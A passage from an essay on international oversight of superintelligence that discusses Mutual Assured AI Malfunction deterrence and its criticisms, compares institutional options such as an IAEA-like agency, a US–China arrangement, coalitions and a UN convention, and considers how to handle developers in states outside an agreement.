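In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states could restrain each other without first agreeing on a treaty, because they would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* also includes strikes on the data centres' energy supply.

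Hendrycks and colleagues see inspections as a complement to deterrence. They rely on a separate policy of keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

In the compliance condition, successful sabotage removes g and adds the wrecked project to L. Sabotage also avoids the problem in Gan's high-risk case, because the responding state does not have to build dangerous AI itself.

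In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the related suggestion that members of an international moratorium should be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes. The airstrike would enforce a treaty, whereas MAIM could operate without one.

Much of the criticism concerns whether the threat would work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence needs a clear red line that rivals can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the threat. It notes that sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. A good red line is also hard to draw. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability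 Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress would be harder for states to observe than the proposal assumes. MIRI adds that deterrence requires a stage of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before it is too late.

Even a credible threat could be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, great powers that feared a rival's rise have sometimes started preventive wars.

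Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that stabilising measures can turn this temptation into deterrence. They may well be right about the temptation. But two governments that both expect sabotage can still disagree about which training run would justify it, so this kind of deterrence needs much of the same monitoring as a treaty. An attack can also destroy that monitoring, as the inspectors' loss of access in Iran illustrates.

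### Institutional options

Several bodies could share the work of oversight. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described four possible institutions: an expert commission, an organisation to set rules, a partnership to spread useful technology, and a safety research project. The main proposals for oversight differ mostly in who would take part and what the overseer could force a developer to do.

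In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence. It would inspect projects above a threshold of capability or resources, require audits and restrict deployment. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes Robinson's more recent version, in which the United States and China would start negotiating immediately and the UN would convene the agency by 2028.

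*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) identifies three main criticisms of an IAEA for AI: states disagree about the risk, software is intangible, and the IAEA has failed. The second criticism applies much more to models than to chips. The third is overstated, given the IAEA's record at declared plants, though the agency does have trouble with enforcement. The paper also discusses an alternative proposed by Trager and colleagues, an organisation that would certify countries' regulation instead of monitoring individual companies and data centres. This would need fewer inspectors, but each certificate would be only as reliable as that country's regulator.

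The United States and China host about 90% of AI compute, and the two could agree on oversight faster than all 193 UN member states could. Scher and colleagues expect them to bring in nearly all other countries. However, each would have to verify the other's compliance, and no higher authority could punish either one for breaking the agreement.

In Miotti's version of a coalition of willing states, members would ban superintelligence at home and act together against outsiders. More than 30 countries had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call by mid-October, according to Komaitis, which suggests that many governments are interested in some form of oversight. A coalition without the United States and China would host only about a tenth of AI compute, but it could still have leverage. For example, the Netherlands could restrict sales by ASML.

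Under a **UN framework convention**, states would first agree on general aims and procedures, then negotiate binding rules in later protocols. The 1985 ozone convention led to the Montreal Protocol two years later, but the 1992 climate convention took more than two decades to lead to the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global AI rules may be politically feasible only after a crisis. A convention could be in place before such a crisis, though perhaps without binding limits.

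One option is a network of national bodies. Komaitis models it on the internet, where separate organisations manage standards and addresses and none runs the whole system. After the Morris worm disrupted the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own incident-response teams, and from 1990 a forum connected them. AI testing institutes could share methods and incident reports in the same way. An Atlantic Council article of July 2026 also favours a federated network, because technical cooperation need not wait for a political agreement. A network would be the quickest option to start but the weakest against a developer that refused to cooperate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* raises the possibility that AI will end up with several overlapping institutions instead of one.

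| Option | Powers | Members | Enforcement among members | A developer in a state that has not joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-like agency | Inspections and audits | Ideally every state | Reports to governments, which decide on penalties | No right to inspect; it can only alert others |
| US–China arrangement | Limits on training, mutual verification | Two states at first | The threat to resume racing | Chip controls and sanctions by both, then possibly disruption |
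| Coalition of the willing | Common rules and shared intelligence | States that agree | Loss of trade and cooperation | Export controls and sanctions, limited by what members supply |
| UN framework convention | General duties, with rules in later protocols | Potentially every state | Mostly reputation, unless a protocol adds penalties | Political pressure, or trade limits if a protocol allows them |
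| Network of national bodies | Testing and incident reports | Testing institutes | National law | Tests of products it sells abroad, and warnings |
| MAIM | Sabotage | No membership | Fear of attack | Sabotage by any state able to carry it out |

### Developers in states outside the agreement

A government outside the agreement can support a project openly, so detection may not be the difficulty. If penalties don't stop the project, the government suffers them but still keeps what it gains from the project. To deter the government, the penalties therefore have to exceed the whole gain, which is unlikely if the government expects AI to make it dominant.

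The members of an IAEA-like agency would choose how to respond, and a permanent member of the Security Council could shield the state hosting the developer. A network of testing institutes could do even less. It could advise governments to keep an unsafe product out of their markets, but this would not affect a project with no foreign customers.

The Montreal Protocol is a more useful precedent. It restricted members' trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a reason to join. A protocol on AI could restrict trade in chips in the same way, and the restriction would have a stronger effect because so few companies make them. But the countries that host those companies would have to join.

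The United States and China together would have the most leverage. Scher and colleagues would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then add sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members of their treaty could take further steps to disrupt the project. The treaty would then resemble MAIM, with a similar risk of war if the host was a nuclear power. If a private group was working without its host's knowledge, it would be better to tell the local police first.

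Export controls and better security mostly delay a follower in catching up with the leader. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which a follower picks up the leader's advances adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. The two measures are not equally hard to carry out, so this comparison does not establish which is the better policy. Both delays are short compared with the time most diplomacy takes.

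An outsider that catches up could end the agreement for everyone else. Finke thinks the outsider's progress could count under treaty law as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify leaving even a treaty with no exit clause. Finke would also include an explicit right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. The notice period would give members time to bring the outsider in or prepare for a race.
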